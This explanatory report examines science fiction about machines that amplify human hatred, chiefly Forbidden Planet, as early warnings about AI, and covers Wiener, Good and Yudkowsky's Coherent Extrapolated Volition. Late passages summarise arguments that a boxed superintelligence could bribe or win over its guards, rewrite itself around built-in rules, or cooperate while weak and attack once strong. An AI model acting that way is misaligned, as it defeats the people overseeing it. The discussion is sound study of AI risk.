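# Science fiction about machines that magnify human destructiveness, read as an early warning about AI

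## What these stories are and what it means to call one a warning

In some science fiction, a powerful machine does harm because human hatred, fear or aggression has passed into it or through it. The central example is the film *Forbidden Planet* (1956), in which an alien people called the Krell built a vast underground machine that turned thought into matter. The machine also carried out their unconscious wishes, which killed them all, and long afterwards it began to carry out those of a human scientist. Such stories range from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", to "Hated in the Nation" (2016), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. Now that capable artificial intelligence (AI) exists, some writers have gone back to these stories and called them early warnings.

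Whether it is right to read these stories as an early warning about AI depends on which stories are included and what a story must do to count as a warning.

### Which stories count

The drives in question are hatred, aggression, fear, jealousy and the wish to dominate, whether or not the person is aware of them. A machine amplifies such a drive when it gives the drive more reach, speed or power than the person could alone. A jealous man who could hurt one rival with a stone can endanger everyone within range of a machine that builds whatever he imagines. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) that "human impotence has hitherto shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly". He was thinking more of muddled purposes than malicious ones, but his reasoning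 applies to both, because weakness limits the harm people can do and a strong enough machine removes that limit.

Plenty of stories about dangerous machines fall outside this definition. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots under a standing order to serve people and guard them from harm forbid anything risky, and operate on the brains of those who still cannot be happy. The harm comes from too much help. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the spaceship computer HAL 9000 kills most of its crew, and Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, reads HAL as a machine with a fixed goal of its own, different from the passengers' goals and unknown to them. (The boundary is a little soft here, since planners on Earth gave HAL its mission and its secret. But what they handed over was a task, with no malice in it.)

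A story about an angry machine also falls outside this group if the anger doesn't come from a person. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962), a survey of computer stories for the magazine *Computers and Automation*, includes Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master", in which a mechanical chess player strangles its maker after losing a game. No person in the story supplies the machine's rage.

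This matters because the psychologist Steven Pinker has objected that frightening stories about AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that natural selection gave one species of primate an appetite for domination, and that intelligence does not by itself produce one. His objection seems right about Bierce's chess player, but it has much less force against a story in which people give the machine that appetite, provided that the author has some account of how they do so.

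### Four routes from a person to a machine

*Forbidden Planet* and six other stories, written between 1920 and 2016, supply four such accounts.

- The machine reads wishes. The Krell device acts on what its users want, including what they do not know they want.
- The machine learns from human records. The artificial workers of *R.U.R.* study human history and take killing and conquest from it.
- The machine inherits its makers' purpose or mind. AM, in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), began as a computer for fighting a world war. The M-5, in the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), runs on a copy of its inventor's patterns of thought. The computers in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) and *WarGames* (1983) control nuclear weapons because governments built them for that.
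- The machine adds up a crowd's demands. In "Hated in the Nation", people name online the person they want dead, and robotic bees kill whoever comes top of the count.

The routes differ in whether the machine itself becomes hostile. A machine that has learned or inherited hostility goes on acting on it after its makers have changed their minds or died. A machine that reads wishes or counts votes has no hostility of its own, and if nobody wished anyone harm, it would have no harmful wish to carry out. An engineer might therefore look for the fault inside the machine in *R.U.R.* or Ellison's story, but an engineer who inspected only the machine in *Forbidden Planet* would find it in perfect working order.

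### Misuse, misalignment and alignment

People who work on AI safety commonly distinguish two sources of harm: misuse, in which a person directs a working AI system to a harmful end, and misalignment, in which the system pursues something nobody intended. Alignment is the attempt to prevent misalignment by making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good.

Writers drew this distinction before the current terms for it existed. Ascher's survey has a theme of destruction "through the misuse of technology" and a separate one that she called literal fulfilment. Among her examples, "Sam Hall" has a computer that works as intended, but its purpose is to help keep a totalitarian government in power. In a story about a railway, someone leaves a seemingly minor detail out of the program that routes and schedules the trains, causing confusion that nobody wanted. Wiener made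 the same distinction in *God and Golem, Inc.* He used the old name of sorcery for the use of great powers for base purposes, and he treated the machine that does exactly as told as a different danger. He warned that a goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it to.

The "or" in the definition of alignment matters because what a user intends and what is good can differ. In "The Pacifist", another of Ascher's examples, an engineer builds a military computer and fits it with a censor circuit. The machine solves problems in pure mathematics but prints an insult when given a military problem. The generals would call it misaligned, while the engineer would say it behaves well. The reverse case is the worrying one, where a machine faithfully does what a hateful user intends and so does not do what is good.

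Stories about amplified drives mostly fall in that gap, so the standard terms "misuse" and "misalignment" fit them badly. Misuse requires someone who means harm, while misalignment suggests a machine that has departed from what people want. None of the Krell meant to kill anyone, so their end was not misuse in the ordinary sense, but the machine did give them something they partly wanted. This can be called misalignment, since nobody intended the result, but the usual remedy of making the machine follow human wishes more closely would have made things worse.

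### The founders as readers of fiction

The first people to think hard about intelligent machines drew openly on fiction. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI risk includes a 1951 passage in which the mathematician Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. Turing compared this to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, in which people destroy their machines after a philosopher suggests that the machines may evolve consciousness and enslave them. Scholars disagree about how far Turing was joking.

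I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was more direct. Good (1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good added, "It is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction," and he thought it sometimes worthwhile to take the genre seriously.

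In Good's remark, "this point" refers to the whole sentence before it, both the claim about the last invention and the proviso about docility, though people often cite the remark as if it concerned control alone. Still, control is part of the point, and Good went straight on to a story in which a machine refuses to design its successor. He had already treated that plot as an engineering problem in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), where he noted that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

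Good's borrowings did not make him gloomy. In the same 1962 essay, he imagined the first two such machines, one American and one Russian, linking up by satellite and deciding to merge. He suggested this as a possible route to world government and guessed 1978 for the date. Eight years later, *Colossus* showed the same link-up starting a dictatorship. The premise alone therefore does little to determine whether the outcome is good or bad.

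Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, foresaw either utopia or the extermination of the human race, and wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Twelve years earlier, Williamson had published a story that Good might have used but apparently did not, about robots with almost exactly that aim.

Wiener preferred older tales, and his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) uses two of them to make separate points. One is "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot remember the spell that stops it. Wiener used it to warn that a machine may act faster than its owner can understand what it is doing, so that the owner learns too late when to switch it off. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output,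 whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200. A man from the factory where his son works then reports that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering the family £200. Wiener wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* that this sort of magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected the same of machines that learn. A machine set to win a war game would pursue victory as its program defined it, even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmer had included survival in the definition.

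Both tales are about misalignment, and neither involves a destructive drive. The apprentice is lazy and the father wants some money. On their own, the tales would be only loosely related to *Forbidden Planet*, but Wiener also asked who would want such machines. He described the "gadget worshiper", a manager who is impatient with human subordinates because they are unpredictable and talk back, and who would be delighted with the robots of *R.U.R.* He thought such a person also likes to shift responsibility for dangerous decisions onto a device. Writing about war games, he said that generals who would lose their purpose and missile companies that would lose their market had reasons not to look closely at what atomic war would do. They resemble the father, who asks for £200 without asking that his son be kept safe. The passage connects the danger of machines that follow orders literally to the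 motives of the people who give the orders.

Good and Wiener found fiction useful for thinking with, but that does not show that the stories were right. Wilks, an AI researcher who doubts the more alarming forecasts, argues that science fiction helped to revive the idea of superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. He is criticising the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Wilks sees HAL behind Bostrom's scenario of an AI that cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong, and he compares Bostrom's machine that turns the whole earth into paperclips to the sorcerer's apprentice. If he is right about the influence, a resemblance between an old story and a modern theory of AI risk may show only that the story shaped the theory. A more useful comparison is between the story and the behaviour of actual machines.

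### Three tests of an early warning

In this report, a story counts as an early warning if it passes three tests: it described a danger, it did so before anyone could observe that danger, and it was specific enough to have guided action.

The story has to come before the relevant evidence, which is about machines, so a date of 1920 or 1956 isn't enough by itself. Čapek's audience already knew that people hate, panic and make war, and a play that merely repeated this would have anticipated nothing. The story has to show how a machine takes up human destructiveness, and what it then does, before there is evidence of either. The timing matters because, as Wiener wrote, people can in principle criticise any machine, but if they understand it more slowly than it acts, their criticism may come long after it could have been useful.

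To count as a warning, a story also has to name a specific mechanism. Burck's 1964 *Fortune* article, *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, treated the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of the science fiction magazines as expressions of one "age-old fear that man's arrogant mind will overleap itself". That fear is so general that nearly every later accident confirms it, and no engineer could use it. "The Monkey's Paw" is much more specific. Its mechanism is an order that leaves out a condition so obvious that nobody thought to state it, and Wiener could apply it to the war-game machine with hardly any change. He explained that such a description is useful because engineers can make a device fail safely when they understand the particular danger. He thought fail-safe design was of very little value against a danger that nobody had yet recognised.

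Someone must also have been able to act on the warning, which means that a person or body had both the power to do something different and a different thing to do. Wiener's examples pass this test because they include possible actions, such as writing survival into the definition of victory, or keeping a handle in the self-steering car so that the passenger can take over before it hits a tree. "Human beings are too wicked for powerful tools" fails, even if it is true, unless the story also gives some hint of which tool to leave unbuilt or whom to keep away from it. This test covers only whether action was possible. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out whether fiction changes what readers and officials do.

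A story can fail these demanding tests and still be worth an engineer's time. Ascher thought science fiction was more valuable for its concern with the social and moral side of technology than for its predictions. Hipple (2020), in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, similarly recommends the genre to engineers and philosophers as an existing stock of thought experiments. A thought experiment can be instructive whenever it was written, but the claim that a story warned people is historical, so one has to check it against what the author wrote, when, and what anybody could have done about it at the time.

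## Forbidden Planet (1956): a machine that carried out unconscious wishes

*Forbidden Planet* began as a cheap monster picture. Allen Adler and Irving Block, who ran a company that made optical effects for films, had an idea called *Fatal Planet* and meant it for a low-budget studio. According to TCM's *Forbidden Planet*, a page from the television channel Turner Classic Movies, they took it to Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer (MGM) instead and acted out the story, including the invisible monster. MGM gave the film a budget of $1 million and later almost doubled it. TCM's account of the pitch mentions the monster but no explanation for it, so the explanation may have come later, from Cyril Hume, the novelist who wrote the screenplay. (Quotations from the film need some care. Klaes (2017), in *Creating Our Own Final Frontier*, quotes dialogue from a 1954 version of the script that never reached the screen.)

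### What the Krell built

In the 23rd century, a space cruiser under Commander Adams lands on the planet Altair 4 to look for survivors of the *Bellerophon*, a ship that had brought scientists there twenty years earlier. The crew find Edward Morbius, a scholar of languages, who lives with his daughter Altaira and a robot called Robby. Morbius wants the visitors to leave. He tells them that a "planetary force" tore his companions limb from limb, sparing only him and his wife (who later died of natural causes), and that it may attack the crew too.

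Morbius has spent twenty years studying the Krell, who died out in a single night 200,000 years ago. Their great project was to free themselves from "physical instrumentalities", meaning any tool needed to get what they wanted. To do this, they built one machine, a cube 20 miles on each side, which maintains itself and still runs. It has 9,200 thermonuclear reactors, according to Wikipedia's article *Forbidden Planet*.

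Morbius shows Adams and the ship's doctor, Ostrow, row after row of power gauges. According to the dialogue, which Polster and Ross transcribe in *Forbidden Planet (1956)* for their collection of mathematics in films, each gauge records ten times as much current as the one before. If there were only thirty gauges, the last would measure currents 10<sup>29</sup> times as large as the first. The equipment that Morbius can operate barely registers on the gauge in the bottom left-hand corner.

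None of the men knows at this point what so much power was for. Adams works it out near the end, in a scene that Filmsite's *Forbidden Planet (1956)* transcribes at length. The machine took its orders from "the electromagnetic impulses of individual Krell brains", and it instantly projected solid matter to any point on the planet, in any shape the user imagined. (The premise had a little science behind it. TCM cites a *Hollywood Reporter* review of March 1956, which pointed out that laboratories had already measured the electrical activity of the brain.)

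The Krell had forgotten that they still had what Sigmund Freud called the id, the unconscious and impulsive part of the mind. Once the machine worked, it acted on every Krell's hidden hatreds as readily as on their plans, and the whole species died in one night.

### How Morbius set it off again

For the next 200,000 years the machine harmed nobody, because no mind on the planet could operate it. Morbius changed that by accident when he used the "plastic educator", a Krell device for testing mental skills, to raise his own intelligence so that he could understand Krell science. Adams later tells him that it also made his unconscious strong enough to operate the great machine, though his conscious mind still lacked the power. Morbius could start the machine, but he couldn't control it and didn't know he was using it.

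After the *Bellerophon* party voted to return to Earth, against Morbius's wishes, a monster killed them. Twenty years later, Adams insists that the United Planets, which he serves, take charge of the Krell discoveries. Morbius replies that humanity is unfit for such power and that he will hand it out in portions, answerable only to his own conscience. By then, something invisible has already wrecked equipment on the ship. It later kills the engineer, Quinn. On another night, it kills three more men while Morbius dozes at a desk in the Krell laboratory and the gauges flicker behind him. The monster vanishes the moment Altaira's scream wakes him, and the gauges begin to settle.

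The machine carries out Morbius's unconscious wishes even when he is awake, so the Krell could not have solved the problem by having it ignore anyone asleep. Quinn seems to die while Morbius is awake and with Adams and Ostrow, and Morbius is certainly awake for the final attack. Altaira has decided to leave with Adams, and the monster comes for her through steel doors 26 inches thick while her father stands beside her, begging her not to believe that it is his.

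Ostrow finds the cause by using the educator on himself, which kills him. Morbius, though far cleverer by now, is the last to accept this explanation. When he does, he confesses that he cannot stop his "evil self", then runs at the monster, shouting that he denies it and gives it up. The monster disappears, but Morbius is fatally injured. Before he dies, he tells Adams which switch will blow up the planet.

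### Five design flaws

An engineer who investigated the deaths would find at least five faults in the design.

1. The input mixes considered wishes with impulses. A plan for a building and a flash of hatred both reach the machine as activity in a brain, and nothing marks one as meant and the other as not. The Krell seem to have relied on having no hatred left, after what Morbius calls "a million years of shining sanity".
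2. Nothing filters the input. The machine never checks whether the thing it is about to make will hurt somebody, and it doesn't ask the user to confirm.
3. Every individual has the machine's full power. Adams warns that it will supply the monster with as much as it needs to get through the doors. On those terms, everyone's safety depends on the worst moment of the worst-tempered user. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ten million people use the machine and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of a murderous impulse on any given night. If those chances are independent, the probability of a night without any such impulse is (1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000.
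4. Action follows at once. Most rages pass, and a machine that waited an hour would give the user time to think better of it.
5. Nobody can safely shut it down. Adams says that it "could never be shut down" at all, which can't be quite right, since Morbius knows of a switch. But that switch destroys the planet, and it takes 24 hours to do so. The Krell had one night.

Some of these faults matter more than others. A reliable filter alone would have saved the Krell. A delay would have stopped attacks caused by passing rages, but not those caused by Morbius's resentment of his visitors, which lasts for days. A cap on each user's power would have left the Krell about as dangerous to one another as people without such a machine. An ordinary off switch would have helped only if somebody had realised in time what to switch off, and Morbius thinks the Krell could hardly have understood what was killing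 them. Wiener made the same point about machines that act faster than their owners understand. The gauges might have revealed the cause, since they surge during an attack and settle when it ends, but Morbius is asleep with his back to them.

### Robby's safeguard

The film also has a machine that filters its orders, the robot Robby. By Klaes's account, Morbius built Robby first thing after the educator raised his intelligence. Robby obeys something like the first law of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which forbids them to harm a human being. *Robbie the Robot* (Sci-fi Interfaces, 2012) describes a scene in which Morbius tells Robby to point a weapon at Adams and fire between the eyes. Robby's dome glows red, and blue sparks run across it. Morbius explains that the robot is stuck between his orders and "his basic inhibitions against harming rational beings". The sparks stop as soon as Morbius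 cancels the command.

Robby's rule concerns what an order would do, so it works however sincerely Morbius gives the order, and it would work equally well on an order from his unconscious. Altaira can also use a code word to override her father's instruction that Robby keep visitors out.

The safeguard has drawbacks, though. When the monster reaches the house, Morbius orders Robby to kill it. Adams says that Robby knows the creature is Morbius's other self, and the robot sputters and shuts down. Keeping to his rule leaves three people without their strongest defender. The rule is also narrow. Robby makes 480 pints of bourbon for the ship's cook without objection, and the cook is out drinking it on the night the monster kills Quinn.

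Robby's rule would need at least one change before it could work in the Krell machine. A household robot can lock up until someone withdraws the order, but a machine that served a whole planet would hardly ever run if it locked up at every hateful thought. It would have to block only the hateful wish and carry on with the rest.

### Whether the Krell machine is an AI

Robby understands speech and weighs orders against a rule, so he is an artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. The Krell machine is much harder to describe that way, because it has no aims of its own. The film never shows it making a plan or protecting itself from Adams, and it stood idle for 200,000 years after the Krell died. Science Fiction Filmsite, a University of Michigan site, blames the disaster on the Krell for making themselves dependent on machines. Calling the Krell machine an AI is an interpretation by later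 writers.

The monster's anatomy probably came from Morbius's own mind, since the machine makes whatever shape its user imagines. A footprint also suggests this. Ostrow makes a plaster cast of it, 37 inches by 19, and finds the build of a four-footed animal in something that walked on two legs, with the claw of a tree-dweller. It fits no known law of evolution, and he calls it a nightmare. If the machine had instead worked out how to turn a vague hatred into a body that could walk to a spaceship and climb aboard, it would resemble an AI system that fills in whatever a short instruction leaves out.

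A viewer in 1956 was more likely to think of the atomic bomb than of computers. The Krell machine has nuclear reactors, Adams's crew fight with an atomic cannon, and Filmsite compares the planet's final explosion to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki eleven years earlier. Viewers already knew that nuclear weapons had greatly increased the harm human hostility could do. *Forbidden Planet* added a machine that carries out wishes its user is unaware of having.

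### Impulse, request and reflection

The monster vanishes as Morbius renounces it, but he is also fatally injured at about the same moment, so the machine may have responded to his change of mind or may have lost its operator. If it responded to his change of mind, it had always been able to act on a considered judgement, and its fault was to give impulses the same authority. An engineer who wanted to build a better version would have to decide which of a person's wishes it should act on.

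Suppose a man plays loud music at two in the morning, and for half a minute the woman next door wants him dead. She would be horrified if anything happened to him.

A machine that acts on impulse kills him before the half minute is up. (Social media feeds that follow what people click on, whatever they say they want, are a much milder relative.)

A machine that acts on spoken requests does nothing, because she hasn't said anything. That makes it far safer, since people say aloud only a fraction of what they feel. But if she tells it to make the noise stop, it could satisfy her literal request by cutting off the electricity to his house, even if he relies on an electric pump to breathe. Wiener found this failure in "The Monkey's Paw". The machine will also hurt him if she is angry enough to ask it to.

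A machine that acts on what she would want after reflection has to predict what she would choose if she were calm and knew the facts. Perhaps she would like to sleep and stay on speaking terms with him, and perhaps she would drop the complaint if she knew he had come home from a funeral. So the machine muffles the sound or does nothing. This seems closest to helping her, but it depends on a prediction about her and on a wish she has neither felt nor spoken. If the prediction is wrong, she may have no way to tell.

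### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to specify a machine that would act on what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses box A and asks for it. His decision is box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Yudkowsky advises anyone who finds a genie to lock it away unless it attends to volition as well as decisions.

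Yudkowsky then gives an example that resembles what happened on Altair 4. Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve, although he consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky doesn't count murdering Steve on Fred's behalf as helping Fred. In a harder version, Fred does decide to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but an examination of his mind shows that he is rationalising and that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, the plan would appal him. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder isn't part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to commit it.

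For humanity as a whole, the proposal is to act on what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky names three quantities that should make the machine cautious:

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as with someone who will complain whether or not he gets a banana.
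- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, and at a long one he would find it incomprehensible.

"Coherent" means the machine acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and few people's wishes conflict with them. Yudkowsky wants it to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If the wishes are too chaotic to read, it should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

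Yudkowsky's proposal reverses most of the Krell's faults. The person's own better judgement filters the input, and no individual can direct the machine alone. The programmers can stop it at any point before a final commitment, but they may not adjust its conclusions to suit themselves.

He didn't think, however, that the Krell's way of dying was the likely one. He expected careless builders to fail much earlier, for instance by training a machine to make people smile and getting a solar system full of tiny smiley faces. To die of a faithfully granted bad wish, people first have to build a machine that grants wishes faithfully, which he regarded as the harder problem. He put Williamson's "With Folded Hands" in the same improbable category. (He was another theorist who borrowed from fiction. He says that he began thinking about volition in this way when he read Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*.)

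Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which has the same main title as Yudkowsky's essay, restates the idea as a way to avoid programming any particular moral theory into a machine. The machine should instead find out which goals we would want on reflection. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately, but he retracted less in the essay than that suggests. He had confused a procedure for asking what humanity wants with a description of a pleasant world to live in, and he kept the procedure while warning that he might scrap it within a year.

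### Whose wishes, whether they agree, and who checks

Yudkowsky raised most of the main objections himself, including the question of whose wishes should count. He proposed counting everyone now alive, with no extra weight for the programmers. To test this answer, he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared making a mistake. He would tell them to include the whole world and to extrapolate beyond their present beliefs, so he thought he should do the same.

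But including everyone means including hateful people. A critic might object that most people are bad. Yudkowsky replied that the critic's disgust at a bad outcome is also a human judgement, which the machine would extrapolate too. This works for Fred and the woman with the noisy neighbour, who would both regret the harm, but not for someone who would still hate others after reflection. Yudkowsky accepted that if only 20% of people cared about being nice, the other 80% might vote to exclude them, or to allow people to create conscious beings and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" but declined to rule it out in advance, because he thought programmers who wrote in their own exceptions would be taking over the world.

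He did hope that hatred would tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis have opposing wishes, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi, who love everyone, adds up. This seems too hopeful when a large group hates a small one, since most of the hatred is then aimed at the same people.

People's wishes might also never converge, however long they reflected. LessWrong Wiki lists this as one of the proposal's two main problems, along with how hard such a machine would be to build. Yudkowsky expected that knowing more and thinking longer would remove many disagreements, but he accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent. In that case he would permit a few other reasonable definitions of "want", and if those failed too, the machine should not force an answer. This is the safe response, but it leaves the builders with no instructions to give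 the machine.

To check the result, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance who would look at the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no. But a good future might still horrify the judge. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, where even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge who vetoes whatever is shocking could block moral progress, but one who has learned to ignore the shock might approve a disaster. He thought some such check might prove necessary but would be hard to set up safely.

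### Imagining something is not wanting it

All of this assumes that the machine can tell a wish from other thoughts. The short story *Positive Feedback Only*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, drops that assumption. Its author planned and edited it, and the AI system Claude wrote the text. In the story, an alien species builds a superintelligence to make reality match what thinking beings want it to be. The system infers their preferences from their mental activity. The aliens rarely picture an event in detail unless they want it to happen, so the system treats a vivid mental image as evidence of a preference, and for them this works very well.

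The system then encounters human beings, who picture things they dread. A researcher spends an afternoon imagining that her grant application will be rejected, and it is. A man driving home imagines, against his will, swerving into oncoming traffic, and the car behind him swerves. Later, the four hostile gods of a popular tabletop wargame become real because so many people are thinking about them. Attempts to contain the gods fail because people have to think about them to plan anything. Nobody can explain the mistake to the system, because it takes a clear explanation as a strong wish, so the survivors train themselves to think blandly.

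The Krell got something they partly wanted, whereas these people get what they fear. Their superintelligence is better designed than the Krell machine in the obvious respects, since it is patient and doesn't act on preferences that conflict with other people's. It fails because its builders mistook a fact about their own minds for a fact about all minds. Yudkowsky's proposal could fail in the same way, since a machine with a false theory of how people think would extrapolate the wrong wishes. His instruction to stop and call a programmer wouldn't help, because the system never detects that anything is wrong.

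The premise is a little hard to accept. A superintelligence that could watch what people do as well as read their thoughts should soon notice how much effort they put into preventing things they imagine, and correct its error. People who imagine burglars buy locks, and a driver who imagines a crash keeps hold of the steering wheel.

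## How Forbidden Planet came to be read as a warning about AI

For most of its history, critics took *Forbidden Planet* to be about the atomic bomb or the unconscious mind, or to be a version of Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, whose magician, daughter and servant spirit correspond to Morbius, Altaira and Robby. People began to treat it as a warning about AI much later, and they disagree about what the warning is.

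### The bomb and the unconscious

The nuclear interpretation is the obvious one for a film of 1956. Filmsite calls the dangers of the Atomic Age its main cautionary theme, and adds the fear of communism in the McCarthy years. The nuclear interpretation explains the reactors and the exploding planet, but not how the Krell died, because none of them decided to kill anyone, as somebody must to drop a bomb.

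That part of the plot comes from Freud. In 1970 the critic Margaret Tarratt titled an essay "Monsters from the Id", after a phrase in the film, and interpreted the monsters of 1950s science fiction more generally as repressed desires. The two interpretations fit together well, since the id's impulses are more dangerous in someone who has a bomb.

Both are mainly about the period when MGM made the film. *Forbidden Planet (1956, Dir. Fred McLeod Wilcox)*, a later critical essay, interprets the film as reflecting Americans' mixture of fascination and anxiety about new technology at the time. That interpretation can be right even if the film foresaw nothing. Some critics cared more about how such films looked and sounded. moviemagg (2015), a film blog, quotes a history of horror films in which Carlos Clarens argued that the art director, the effects department or the soundtrack could convey the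 themes without much help from the director. Clarens admired the electronic score of *Forbidden Planet* but disliked its monster.

### Harris and the two halves of the Krell machine

Harris (2001), in *The Return of the Krell Machine*, treated the machine as a forecast. He accepted that it probably began as a metaphor for nuclear energy, but thought the bomb was only one product of a broader trend in which people were getting cleverer and better at making things, with each kind of progress speeding up the other.

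Harris compared the machine's power over matter to nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects atom by atom. The physicist Richard Feynman had argued in 1959 that no physical law seemed to forbid it. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler described programmable "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would grab atoms and bond them into any stable structure. A mist of much larger machines, each about the size of a single-celled animal, might lock together into a chair when somebody asked for one. Harris thought that anyone who could do this by thinking would be approaching the Krell's power. But he noted that friction and heat would limit the machines' speed and that the machines could not turn lead into gold, so he placed their likely power between Robby's and the Krell machine's.

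Harris likened the machine's size and complexity to runaway computing, which is Good's intelligence explosion, later called "the singularity". He reported forecasts that computers would equal the human brain in raw power between 2015 and 2030, and he thought a sudden leap beyond human intelligence quite probable before the middle of the century. He expected runaway computing and nanotechnology each to lead to the other. A sufficiently clever computer would work out how to control atoms, and nanotechnology would then give it "muscle".

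Harris was pessimistic about controlling a superintelligent machine. One precaution would be to keep it away from the physical world and let it send out only censored messages. Harris compared this to using chimpanzees to guard human prisoners at Alcatraz. If the machine had enough contact with the world to be very useful, it would also have enough to win over some of its guards. It might earn money, bribe outlaws or influence legislation.

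Another precaution would be to build in Asimov's laws of robotics, as Morbius did with Robby. Harris called their absence from the Krell machine a monumental error. But he doubted that anyone could make such laws permanent, because a machine must be able to rewrite itself to become cleverer than its makers, and it could then get around its own rules. He quoted the proverb about training up a child in the way he should go, and could only hope, as parents do, that the machine would not depart from it "too badly".

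These arguments are about a machine that escapes or rewrites itself, and the Krell machine does neither. Harris discussed the film's own danger in a single paragraph, which he introduced as "the other Krell lesson". Leaving aside what computers may want, he asked what happens when people get everything they want, consciously and unconsciously. He thought an economy driven by fads and impulses was already doing frightening things to people and the living world, and he wondered what would happen if technology amplified those effects without limit. He had no remedy and said he saw no better economic system.

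### From ChatGPT to the seventieth anniversary

The release of ChatGPT in 2022 gave people a widely used system to compare with *Forbidden Planet*. In 2023 the analyst Steve Conway interviewed Paul Muzio, a former vice president for supercomputing at Network Computing Systems, and published the questions and answers in *Unraveling the Fiction and Reality of AI's Evolution*. Muzio called the film "the most profound prognostication of machines with super-human intelligence". He thought it had foretold the metaverse, a planetary version of Google, and direct communication between brains and machines.

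Muzio also said that the Krell were trying to build an eternal machine in which their minds could live for ever, whereas Morbius says they were trying to do without tools. Muzio worried that real computers might take over the design of their own chips, and that people might become too dependent on intelligent systems to look after themselves. Neither worry has much to do with how the Krell died, because the machine they had already built was powerful enough to kill them.

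In 2026, seventy years after the release of *Forbidden Planet*, at least four writers connected the film with AI. Others treated it only as film history. *'Forbidden Planet' at 70* (2026), for example, describes it as *The Tempest* in space and a forerunner of *Star Wars*.

Peck (2026), in *Is Earth on its way to becoming the 'Forbidden Planet'?*, calls the Krell machine "a kind of mother of all data centres". Peck, who used to lecture in film history, argues that AI can become a vehicle for greed, jealousy, fear and aggression, deliberately or by accident. He thinks these impulses already show in the rivalry between AI entrepreneurs, and that AI could give them the means to create new pathogens, chemical weapons and crippling cyberattacks, or to start a nuclear war.

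In an essay for *The Conversation*, Cameron Shackell (2026) suggests that AI is "amplified id", an expression of old appetites for better weapons, more resources and a godlike place in the universe. He quotes Elon Musk's prediction of an age when "anybody can have anything they can think of". He remarks that the Krell had the same dream, and in his view they died because their machine succeeded.

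The Krell's machine worked in the sense that it did exactly what they had built it to do. But they had wanted a machine that would serve their considered purposes, and the one they designed also served their hatreds, so the design itself was flawed.

Shackell also compares Morbius's repeated use of the Krell educator to screen addiction. Morbius tells himself that he wants knowledge, but Shackell thinks he keeps going back to feel cleverer than other people. This is a good observation about Morbius, and it suggests a motive he would not admit to for keeping the machine. It is less useful for understanding how an AI system could turn such a motive into violence.

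Goldberg (2026), in *History Lessons from the Future*, recommended the film's monsters to readers of the trade magazine *Electronic Design* as a lesson about the hazards of AI. Then, in September, Gibson and Laporte asked "Are we the Krell?" on *Security Now*, a podcast about computer security. Steve Gibson thought the Krell were the right model for the end of the world, and that people had instead been afraid of Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* series. He had been urging listeners to watch the film since at least June 2025, when he assigned it to anyone who did not know it in TWiT's *AI Vulnerability Hunting* (2025).

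TWiT's *Are We the Krell?* (2026), an AI-generated and human-reviewed summary of the episode, attributes to Gibson the view that language models have no wants or awareness of their own. On this account, the danger is that someone, through malice or carelessness, will ask a powerful system for something hugely destructive and the system will comply. When AI systems break out of their restrictions, it is usually because they followed instructions too literally.

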